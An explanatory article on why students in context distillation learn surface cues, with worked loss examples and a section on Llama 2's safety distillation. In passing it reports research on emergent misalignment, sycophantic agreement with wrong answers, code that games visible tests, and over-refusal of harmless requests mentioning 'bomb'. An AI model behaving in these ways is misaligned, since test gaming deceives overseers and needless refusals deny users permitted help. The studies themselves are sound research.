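# Shortcut solutions in context distillation: when a model trained to act as if prompted learns surface cues instead

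## What context distillation trains, and what counts as a shortcut

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. A prompt is text that a developer places before the user's input, such as instructions, sample conversations or a description of the assistant the model should act as. A prompt changes the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a chosen set of examples. Context distillation uses fine-tuning to reproduce the prompt's effect, so developers can then leave the prompt out.

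In context distillation, a *prompted teacher* receives the prompt and produces answers or token probabilities. A *student* learns to reproduce them from the *distillation inputs* alone, which are the questions or texts without the prompt. The two models often start as copies of one network, so the prompt is the only difference between them. A student can match its teacher closely on the distillation inputs and still act differently on other inputs. A shortcut is one possible cause, and distinguishing it from other causes requires looking at what the training rewards.

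### Fourteen conversations in the weights

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted a general-purpose assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they began with a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the prompt ad hoc, before the team built any of its tests. The prompt worked, but it left room for only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens their models could take in at once.

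Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would be simpler, but it has a different effect from putting them in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a small counting experiment. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list learns that texts of this kind are common, so it does not start at 64 when given an empty prompt.

To get the first effect into the weights, the team took ordinary text samples and put the prompt before each one, with a marker in between for the start of a new conversation. They ran their largest model (52 billion parameters) on this text and recorded the 50 most probable next tokens at each position. Then they fine-tuned models of every size, from 13 million parameters up, to give the same probabilities for the same text without the prompt. Half of the text was generic pretraining data, the mix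 of web pages, books and code that such models first learn from. The other half came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with the answers labeled as the assistant's to keep the format close to dialogue. Anthropic kept this method, including the half-and-half mix, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on "many but not all" of the evaluations. Prompting and distillation lowered the toxicity of generated text by similar amounts in the larger models, and both slightly reduced accuracy on a word-prediction test. In live conversations, paid raters preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that the distilled model is somewhat worse.

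In the team's harm evaluations, models with the prompt were better at choosing the harmless one of two responses. This was less expected, because none of the prompt's fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The prompt seems to have evoked a general character, which the model then applied to situations the prompt didn't cover. This is encouraging for distillation, since a student that imitates such a teacher might acquire the character too. But the evidence is thin, because the team wrote the comparisons itself, about fifty per category, and choosing between two ready-made responses is easier than writing a good one.

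### What the loss rewards

Write $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for a distillation input and $D$ for the distribution from which the inputs come. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for those of a student with weights $\theta$, training minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c,x)\;\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Askell and colleagues used a single fixed prompt and a broad corpus for $D$; Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, left $D$ for the developer to choose. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

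$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the teacher and student agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives 90% to one continuation and 10% to another. A student that gives each 50% has a divergence of about 0.37, while a student that gives the first only 1% has a divergence of about 3.8. The penalty is largest when the student gives very low probability to a continuation that the teacher gives high probability. For a longer text, the divergences at each token position are added together, each computed on the text up to that point. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the teacher and student changes its value. Newer on-policy methods, in which the student generates the answers and the teacher scores each token, often make this swap. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026)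 is one example.

The expectation in the formula averages over $D$, so an input that $D$ never produces has no effect on the loss. If two students agree with the teacher on every distillation input, but only one also agrees with it on all other inputs, both have zero loss, and nothing in the training favors the one that agrees everywhere.

The original prompt is itself one such uncovered input. The student trains without it, so its behavior with the prompt restored receives no training signal. Restoring the prompt can lower accuracy, even though it only repeats what the student has already absorbed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested 14 combinations of models and tasks after on-policy distillation, and restoring the prompt clearly lowered accuracy in 8 of them. A small Llama model that had absorbed a prompt for medical exam questions scored 74.8% without the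 prompt and 65.3% with it. Before distillation, the prompt had raised the same model's score from 60.0% to 73.2%. In another test, a larger Llama model distilled only on the medical questions became substantially worse at classifying harmful posts. Each result comes from a single training run, but the direction recurs across models.

Although the loss does not cover inputs outside $D$, the student's behavior on them is not arbitrary, because all inputs pass through the same weights and a change made for one kind of input usually affects others. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a teacher prompted to have some preference writes material unrelated to it, and a student fine-tuned on that material acquires the preference anyway, mainly when both models start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt shifts the teacher's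 activations in a particular direction and that fine-tuning on the outputs installs a similar shift in the student. Removing that direction from the teacher, with the prompt still in place, largely prevented the transfer. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the spread of a fine-tuned trait, such as flattering the user, to domains absent from the training data follows a regular statistical relationship across several model families. Researchers can therefore study how the starting weights, architecture and training procedure shape a student's behavior on new inputs, but the loss alone cannot guarantee that this behavior is what the developer wants.

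### Shortcuts

The word "shortcut" in this sense comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In their example, a simple network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned to classify by position instead of shape.

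At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A person assumes that shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the pictures indicates this. Testing a model on more pictures from the same source would not reveal that it had learned one of the other rules. Geirhos and colleagues use this to distinguish shortcuts from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind, whereas a shortcut works on both and fails only on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ in kind from the training inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same difficulty in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, where models with equally strong scores on held-out data behaved very differently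 in deployment.

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the definition into symbols. Let $\theta^*$ be the intended solution and $\theta_s$ the shortcut. Then

$$L_{\text{in}}(\theta_s)\approx L_{\text{in}}(\theta^*)\quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{out}}(\theta_s)\gg L_{\text{out}}(\theta^*),$$

where the subscripts stand for the training distribution and a different one. They also built a case small enough to follow by hand. A network learns from noisy points on the curve $1.5x^5+2x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. The curve $1.5x^4+2x$ never strays more than about 0.12 from it on that range, but at $x=2$ the two are 24 apart. When the network received the value of $x^4$ as an extra input during training, it followed the second curve closely between 1 and 2, even though every training point had come from the first. With $x^5$ as the extra input it followed the first.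 With neither hint it followed neither curve, and in all three cases its fit on the training range was practically the same. The data had left the choice open, and a detail of the set-up settled it.

Larger models and datasets have not eliminated shortcut learning. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images on 124 misleading patterns from realistic pictures, and even the strongest models often relied on those patterns.

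In context distillation, the prompt usually indicates the *intended rule*, such as refusing if the intent is harmful or answering in the language of the question. A *surface cue* is a word, topic, format or tone that accompanies the behavior in the distillation inputs but isn't the reason for it. A student takes a shortcut when it learns to produce the behavior in response to such a cue. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution depends on who is judging and, for complex problems, is mostly impossible to write down. Context distillation partly eases this problem because the prompted teacher can still produce a reference answer to any new input.

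### Four reasons for a bad answer

Suppose a shop prompts a model to answer complaints formally and all other messages casually, and then distills the prompt into a student model. In the distillation inputs, nearly every complaint contains the word "refund" and few other messages do. After training, a customer thanks the shop for a quick refund, and the student replies with a formal apology. The prompted teacher would have answered casually, but the student has learned a shortcut, which is to treat the word "refund" as the sign of a complaint.

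Another customer sends a sarcastic complaint and gets a cheerful reply. If the prompted teacher also mistakes the sarcasm for praise, the student has matched its teacher, as it was trained to. This is a *teacher error*. A third customer asks when a parcel will come, and the student invents a date. During training, the teacher's prompt included each customer's order record, so its answers contained real dates that nobody could work out from the message alone. This is an *information gap*. Finally, a student that never learned to match its teacher well gets the tone wrong even on everyday messages like those it trained on. This is a *poor fit*.

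The basic test is to run the prompted teacher and the unprompted student on the same new inputs and compare their answers. If both answer badly, the problem probably lies with the teacher. If only the student does, distillation introduced the problem, and a second check is needed to find out how.

| Cause | Prompted teacher on the new input | Student on the new input | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
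| Teacher error | Bad | Bad in the same way | None needed |
| Information gap | Good | Bad | The teacher loses its advantage without the facts specific to that input |
| Shortcut | Good | Bad | The errors follow a surface cue |
| Poor fit | Good | Bad | The student disagrees with the teacher even on fresh inputs of the trained kind |

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) uses a version of the comparison on problems that students had solved before distillation and failed afterwards. In reasoning tasks, these students often reached a correct intermediate answer, began an unneeded round of checking and switched to a wrong one. Teachers given the same partial answers stayed correct 89–95% of the time, so the paper attributes the failures to instability from distillation and rules out missing knowledge. The comparison does not show that this instability was a shortcut.

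Students do inherit errors from their teachers. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared translation students with models of the same size trained on the original data. The students had never seen those data directly, yet they memorized more of them and hallucinated more often. A student's error can also come from the teacher without matching the teacher's error exactly. For *ErrOPD* (2026), researchers planted a fault in a teacher that wrote lists of item codes, so that in 18.5% of its answers the seventh code was a fixed string that appeared in no input. Over a short training run, the student learned to depart from the real codes but did not learn the teacher's string.

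A trained student can outperform the prompted model. *UniSD* (2026), a study of self-distillation, tested the original model with the same kinds of context used in training. The best prompted version averaged 69.0 over six benchmarks, while the trained student averaged 73.3 without any context. The result does not carry over directly, because that student used the contexts to check the reliability of its training signal and did not simply imitate a prompted teacher. But it is still a reason to measure the teacher on the new inputs instead of assuming that it answers them well.

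**Information gap.** Here the limit is mathematical. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, consider a teacher whose prompt contains extra information $R$ that changes from input to input. The student has access only to $z$, the problem and the text written so far. The best it can do is to match the teacher's average over everything that $R$ might have been:

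$$p^*(\cdot\mid z)=\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\big[p_T(\cdot\mid z,R)\big].$$

The loss that remains equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and $R$ given $z$, which measures how much knowing $R$ would help predict the token once $z$ is known. If the hidden information makes the teacher certain of answer A in half the cases and of answer B in the other half, and the student can't tell the two kinds of case apart, the best student gives each answer a probability of 50%. A loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, then remains however long the student trains. Researchers in imitation learning call this the imitation gap, and the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) traces the wider idea of learning from a teacher's private information to work from 2009.

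Wang and colleagues point out that there is no such remainder when every input has the same prompt, because the student has nothing to guess. In the shop example, the student can learn the rule about tone from the messages, but it can't learn the delivery dates from them, although both came from the same teacher. *DAPD* (2026) likewise divides a teacher's guidance into the part a student can recover from its own prompt and the part that depends on the hidden reference answer.

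Where the prompt does vary, swapping its contents shows how much they contributed. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts at mathematics problems partway and let a small model continue them. The model reached the right answer in 77% of continuations when its prompt included the reference solution and in 37% when it didn't. An empty reference also gave 37%, and the solution to an unrelated problem gave 32%, so the gain came from the content of the solution.

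An information gap can also produce a shortcut. According to *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the loss that no student can remove still pushes the weights during training toward accidental correlations between the input and the hidden information. For example, a student that has no access to the delivery date may learn to associate certain dates with certain products.

**Poor fit.** Some students fail to match their teachers even on the training data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often student and teacher gave the same top answer in image classification. Agreement passed 99% with a small network and enough images of handwritten digits. It stayed far lower with a larger network and a harder set of photographs, although the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. They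 considered two explanations. The distillation data may be insufficient to distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one, or the optimization may fail, so that the student already disagrees with the teacher on the training data. They found the second to be a key reason for the low agreement, but a shortcut is possible only under the first. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found agreement below 100% throughout, so some disagreement on new inputs is normal, and the important question is whether it grows when the inputs change in kind.

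Task accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring how closely a student agrees with its teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak link between the two in language models. A student may score well while following different rules from its teacher.

**Shortcut.** Ruling out the other causes makes a shortcut likely, and varying the suspected cue while keeping the reason for the behavior fixed makes the case much stronger. The shop would send both the student and the prompted teacher complaints without the word "refund" and friendly messages with it. If the tone of the student's replies depends on the word while the teacher's depends on whether the message is a complaint, the student has learned the cue. Testing the teacher matters because it can also react to surface cues, and a student that copies such a reaction has made no error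 of its own.

Running the original model on the same inputs, without the prompt or distillation, also helps show whether the student has reverted to its earlier answers, as it may on unfamiliar topics. If so, its replies on those topics will show no effect of the prompt, and the cue it has learned is the topic itself.

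## How the range of training inputs decides between rules that fit equally well

In one experiment, Snell and colleagues distilled the same teacher into two students, which learned different rules because their distillation inputs differed. The four classification tasks covered text completion, dialogues, questions about tweets and story titles, and each had its own number. The teacher saw a task's written instructions and an input. The student saw the input with only the number, such as "[0]", and had to learn which task the number stood for. The researchers then shuffled the numbers among the tasks and distilled again, mainly to test whether a new round of context distillation could overwrite an old one.

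They foresaw that a student could often identify the task without reading the number, because inputs for different tasks look different. In their example, one number stands for judging the sentiment of a text and comes with movie reviews, while another stands for deciding whether a text is about sports and comes with news articles. A student could take the shortcut of judging sentiment whenever it sees a movie review, whatever the number.

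The researchers therefore measured accuracy in two ways. The right-number score is the student's accuracy when each input comes with the number of its own task. For the wrong-number score, the input comes with another task's number, but only a correct answer to the original task counts. A student that follows the numbers should score low here, because a news article with the sentiment number calls for an answer about sentiment. These are the average scores over the four tasks after the reassignment, in percent:

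| Model | Right number | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted teacher (sees instructions, no number) | 81 | – |
| Student before distillation | 49 | 48 |
| Student trained with one task's inputs per number | 68 | 61 |
| Student trained with all inputs under every number | 70 | 16 |

Before distillation, the student had not learned what the numbers meant, so changing them made almost no difference. It still scored 49, apparently because it could infer the task from some inputs. On story titles, it was right about 80% of the time with either number.

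Training with only one task's inputs for each number improved the answers but left this habit mostly in place. Each input was paired with its own task's number, so going by the number and going by the kind of text gave the same answer. Reassigning the numbers did not help either. The news articles in the illustration would get a new number, but the teacher would still answer them about sports, so a student that ignored the numbers could keep using the same rule.

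In the mixed version, each number came with all four kinds of input. A news article with the sentiment number received a teacher's answer about sentiment, so a student relying on the kind of text would get it wrong. Such an input is a *separating example*, a training input on which the surface cue and the intended rule lead to different answers. The mixed version had better *coverage*, meaning its distillation inputs included more of the range of possible inputs, especially the combinations that separate the two rules. The difference hardly shows in the right-number scores, which were 68 and 70.

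The other explanations for a bad answer fit poorly here. The student can tell from the number which task to do, so there is no information gap. Teacher error is also unlikely. The mixed student trained on the same teacher's answers and had a low wrong-number score, so the teacher must have followed its instructions on most mismatched inputs.

The experiment is small, with four tasks and an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022, and its results vary by task. On story titles, even the mixed student scored 44 under the wrong number. On dialogues, it scored 0 under the wrong number, as it should, but only 47 under the right one, where the teacher scored 74. A wrong-number score can also be above zero by coincidence if two tasks share possible answers. The results are good evidence that coverage changed the rule the student learned, but they don't reliably indicate how large the effect would be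 in a current model.

### The loss that a keyword rule leaves

A simplified refusal case shows how separating examples change the loss. Suppose a prompt tells the teacher to refuse harmful requests, and the distillation inputs include 500 harmful requests containing the word "bomb", all of which the teacher refuses. The dataset also contains $n$ added harmless requests with the same word, such as questions about the history of the atomic bomb, and the teacher answers them all. To keep the arithmetic short, the example treats each response as a single choice between refusing and answering, about which the teacher is certain.

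A keyword-only student can detect the word and nothing else. It has to give every "bomb" request the same probability of refusal, $q$. Its divergence from the teacher is $-\log q$ on a harmful request and $-\log(1-q)$ on a harmless one. If $p=500/(500+n)$ is the harmful share, the average loss per "bomb" request is

$$L(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/q=(1-p)/(1-q)$, so the best choice is $q=p$. The student refuses at the teacher's overall rate, without regard to which requests deserve it. With no harmless requests, $p=1$ and the loss is zero. With 10 of them it is

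$$\tfrac{500}{510}\log\tfrac{510}{500}+\tfrac{10}{510}\log\tfrac{510}{10}\approx 0.0194+0.0771\approx 0.097,$$

and with 100 it is

$$\tfrac{500}{600}\log\tfrac{600}{500}+\tfrac{100}{600}\log\tfrac{600}{100}\approx 0.152+0.299=0.451.$$

The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give.

| Harmless "bomb" requests | Best refusal probability | Loss per "bomb" request | Total over all "bomb" requests |
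|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.097 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.833 | 0.451 | 270 |

A student that goes by intent has zero loss in every row. In the top row, the keyword rule does equally well. Adding ten harmless requests breaks the tie, but the best keyword rule still refuses harmless "bomb" requests 98% of the time. The training pressure to abandon that rule is also weak at first. If the distillation set has 10,000 inputs and the student matches the teacher on everything else, the keyword rule raises the average loss by only about 0.005 nats with ten harmless requests and 0.027 with a hundred. A developer watching the average would probably not notice either increase.

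This remaining loss has the same form as the loss from an information gap. Here, though, the request itself contains the missing fact, so a student can remove the loss by learning to read that fact.

However, a model can also fit these examples without reading the intent. If all the harmless requests are about bath bombs, the rule "refuse 'bomb' unless 'bath' is present" also has zero loss, but a model following it would still refuse a question about the Manhattan Project that mentions the bomb. A large model could even memorize ten exceptions one by one. The examples that separate the rules therefore need to be varied as well as numerous, which is one reason some safety datasets pair harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. Developers also have to anticipate which words need such examples. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, refused some harmless requests containing "bomb".

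### Why training often settles on the cue

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the model's choice between them is not random. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, a language model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuned model treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge" because the two sentences share all their words. Only 90% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap had the label "entailment". By the calculation above, a rule based on overlap alone leaves about 0.325 nats of loss per such pair, so training did penalize relying on the cue. Other studies had shown that a classifier could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy,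 so the model had a better feature available but did not use it.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that the result depends on how easily the model can extract each feature and how many training examples contradict the cue. They measured ease of extraction by *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels for a set of inputs to someone who already has the inputs and trains a classifier on the labels as they arrive. As the classifier improves, the remaining labels need fewer bits, so a feature that a classifier learns quickly has a short description length.

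The researchers first tested the idea on a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2. They started with 200,000 training sequences, half with both the cue and the intended feature and half with neither, and then replaced some of them with separating examples, which contained only the cue. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the network made no errors once separating examples made up 0.1% of the training set. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, its description length was about 398 kilobits, compared with 0.37 kilobits for the cue, and the network kept using the cue even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

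The pattern held for pretrained language models that judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each of 20 pairings matched an intended feature, such as subject-verb agreement, with a cue, such as the opening word "often". The models needed fewer separating examples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the cue, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, the model family that Snell and colleagues also used.

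When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the cue, models learned it without any examples that separated the two. Models therefore don't always learn a shortcut when it fits the training data as well as the intended rule. Lovering and colleagues call the relationship between ease of extraction and the learned rule a correlation, because they did not vary how easy a feature was to extract to see whether the rule changed.

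How easily a model can extract a feature depends on what it has already learned. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), a study of the language model RoBERTa, distinguishes a model's ability to represent a linguistic feature from its tendency to use that feature when a surface feature would also work. It concludes that pretraining can produce both, but the tendency requires abundant data. A current model may therefore need fewer separating examples than the one in the task-number experiment. But the conclusion is about grammar, and does not establish that harmful intent has become easier to extract than a word like "bomb". *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the account to models that learn from rewards, so the bias is not limited to training on labeled examples.

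A model's architecture also affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut in the stars-and-moons example, because it processes every part of an image in the same way.

A network can come to rely mainly on a cue even when the cue fits the training data worse than the intended feature does. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it. They built artificial data in which each example combined two features. The intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The other was less reliable, but they amplified its signal to make it more available. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the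 same data, because even an optimal classifier can make some use of an imperfect feature.

When the more available feature was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, even when it was right 85% of the time and the other feature was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks showed a larger bias toward the available feature. Purely linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In pictures containing a circle and a square, an image classifier favored the color of the larger shape, although the color of the smaller shape was more reliable.

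Hermann and colleagues support this with a proof for two-layer networks, which relies on an approximation for very wide networks and several other simplifications. The bias appears in networks with a common kind of nonlinear unit but not in linear networks.

A single word is probably more available in this sense than harmful intent, which depends on how a whole request fits together, but none of these experiments compares the two. Availability is also hard to measure in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the correct label, so the two are not independent. On a set of bird photographs with several shortcuts, the measure missed one that the network learned later than another.

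Training can fail to find a good rule even when that rule fits the training data, as an experiment on images shows. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training picture, using the same position and color for every picture of a class. A standard network trained on the altered pictures classified 15.6% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 94% for a network trained on normal pictures.

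The network trained on normal pictures was still about 99.5% accurate on the altered ones, so recognizing the objects would have solved the altered training set almost perfectly. The second network learned to rely on the pixels instead. By the time it reached 90% training accuracy, its weights had moved much less from their starting values than those of a network learning from normal pictures. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training tends to stop at a solution near the starting weights when one exists.

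Their next result matters more for context distillation, where the student is normally a capable model from the start. They fine-tuned a network that had already learned the intended rule from normal pictures, and after training on the altered ones it also ended up with the pixel rule. The pixel cue is extreme because it predicts the class perfectly, but a distillation set in which every "bomb" request is harmful likewise has no example that contradicts its cue.

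### Wider coverage is harder to fit

The obvious remedy is to distill on a wider range of inputs. Stanton and colleagues tested how much this helps with image classifiers. If uninformative distillation data were the main reason for their students' low agreement with their teachers, more varied inputs should greatly increase that agreement.

With a teacher made of five networks, their best method for varying the training pictures raised agreement between student and teacher on test pictures only modestly, to 86%. Ordinary cropping and flipping already gave 84.5% once they adjusted how sharply the teacher's probabilities favored the top answer. Pictures of pure noise and pictures from unrelated sources lowered agreement. A wider range of inputs therefore helps only if the added inputs are relevant to the behavior the student is supposed to learn.

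Varied inputs also made training harder. In one set-up where student and teacher had the same architecture, combining rotation, vertical flips and color changes reduced their agreement on the training pictures to about 60%. Yet this combination gave better agreement on test pictures than some methods that fit more closely in training. Widening the distillation inputs will therefore probably raise the training loss, but a higher loss alone does not mean that distillation has failed.

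To find out why the fit was poor, Stanton and colleagues simplified the task and trained for longer. Increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised training agreement only from about 79% to 83%. Setting the student's initial weights to a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones helped more. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the blend, the student settled on a solution that disagreed substantially with the teacher, but at 37.5% agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference.

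In context distillation, the student usually starts as an exact copy of the teacher, which looks favorable by this standard. But those weights produce the teacher's behavior only with the prompt, so how close the student starts to a good solution depends on how much the prompt changes the model's behavior. In the task-number experiment, mixing the inputs did not lower right-number accuracy, but both students stayed more than ten points below the teacher. Some of that gap may come from poor fit, which more examples that separate the rules would not correct.

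In on-policy distillation, the training inputs include what the student has written so far, so changing how the student answers also changes the range of inputs it trains on. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher, mathematics problems and reference solutions fixed and changed only whether students wrote short direct answers or long reasoning during training. Students that wrote short answers improved on the original model, while those that wrote long reasoning did worse than it.

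### When the broader rule comes out ahead

Fine-tuning can also teach a rule that is too broad, spreading a behavior far beyond the training inputs. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*. Researchers fine-tune a safety-trained model on bad answers in one domain, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, and the model then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The financial data fit both a narrow rule, "give bad advice about money", and a broad one, "give bad advice", because they include no good advice on other subjects.

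Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to reach the narrow rule without changing the data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. Some schedules periodically raise the step size, which might move the model from one solution to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and clearly better behavior on general questions, which would suggest that training could reach a narrower solution. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested on more questions. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, broad misalignment grew as training loss fell.

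This supports the view that training can favor the broad rule, but it does not prove that a narrow rule is hard to learn. The schedule search covered only one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the runs reached the same solution or different solutions that all spread beyond the training inputs.

Another of their results suggests that part of the spread may not come from learning a broad rule. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated ones also caused it to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers do not teach a model to be harmful, so a more likely explanation is that any further training undoes some of the earlier safety training.

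The broad outcome can be reconciled with the shortcut results. A model that follows the same rule everywhere does not have to detect anything in the input. If every training example shows bad advice, "always give bad advice" is both sufficient and simple. When the "bomb" student's distillation set also contains ordinary requests that the teacher answers, refusing everything would not match the teacher. The student then needs some condition for refusing, and the word is an easy one to find. A preference for easily extracted features could therefore produce a rule that is too broad in one dataset and a rule that depends on the wrong detail in another. No experiment here tests that explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

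The strongest evidence that neither outcome is automatic comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned each model to show one behavior, using the same system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) in every training example. Two rules therefore fit the data equally well: "always do this" and "do this only under this prompt". They trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, 15 prompts and four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They measured *narrowness* as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts.

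Behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behavior learned under some more unusual prompts stayed confined to those prompts. Zhao and colleagues could partly predict this before any fine-tuning. For each prompt, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average under the model's default setup. The further a prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behavior spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other. They propose that a default persona, the model's usual assistant character, underlies the more specific ones, so changing it changes them all.

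They also changed the distance directly, using what is in effect context distillation. They trained a model on general web text to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did with its default set-up. Behaviors later fine-tuned under the playful prompt spread much further. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for agreeing with wrong solutions, from 18.5 to about zero for gaming the tests, and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Matching the playful prompt to other personas also reduced narrowness, but by less. An earlier round of distillation can therefore change how far a later behavior spreads, even when the two are about unrelated subjects.

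A context-distilled student usually trains without a system prompt, which is the default set-up. If Zhao and colleagues are right, its new behavior should carry over to many other prompts. But even a behavior that persists under every system prompt could still depend on a surface cue, such as the word "bomb". Carrying over to other prompts also wouldn't prevent the failure in the task-number experiment, where the student was supposed to respond to a detail of the input but could ignore it without penalty.

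Adjusting the training procedure has been only a limited substitute for examples that separate the rules. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* tested two common ways of restraining fine-tuning, limiting updates to a small set of directions and penalizing large weights. Both left the relationship between learning a trait and spreading it mostly unchanged, so less spread generally came with less learning in the trained domain. For unsafe advice, updating only later layers reduced spread at a similar level of learning, but the reason is still unknown.

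Zhao and colleagues had more success adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty increases as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of a reference persona, which constrains behavior that the training examples alone leave open. In supervised fine-tuning, it kept behaviors from spreading beyond the context they were trained in. In reinforcement learning on code, it reduced the rate of test gaming from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the models kept their accuracy gains.

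## Llama 2's safety distillation: vague answers, false refusals and lost nuance

Meta used context distillation to improve the safety of Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version of the language models it released openly in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and shows some of its failures, including answers that became vague and refusals of harmless requests. Several details of Meta's account suggest that the prompted teacher was already giving these bad answers, although the distillation inputs make a shortcut the obvious explanation. Those inputs were all requests that annotators had written to provoke unsafe behavior, and few of them could teach the model to tell a sensitive word from a harmful intent.

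### Meta's procedure

Context distillation was one of three techniques Meta used to make Llama 2 safer. Meta first fine-tuned the model on requests and safe answers from trained annotators. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compared several answers to the same request and chose the safest, and Meta used these choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers as the annotators would. Meta then trained the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, using a second reward model to score helpfulness. Context distillation was a quick way to improve the model's answers to the hardest requests, and RLHF could then refine those answers.

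To write an adversarial request, annotators combined a risk category with a style of attack. The categories were criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law. The attacks included role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. For each request, distillation went as follows:

1. Meta generated a *safety preprompt*, a short instruction to go before the request, from templates with adjectives such as "responsible" or "wise". A simple one reads "You are a safe and responsible assistant."
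2. Llama 2-Chat answered the request with the preprompt in place.
3. The safety reward model scored this answer and the model's original answer.
4. If the new answer scored higher, Meta fine-tuned the model to give it in response to the request alone. Otherwise Meta discarded it.

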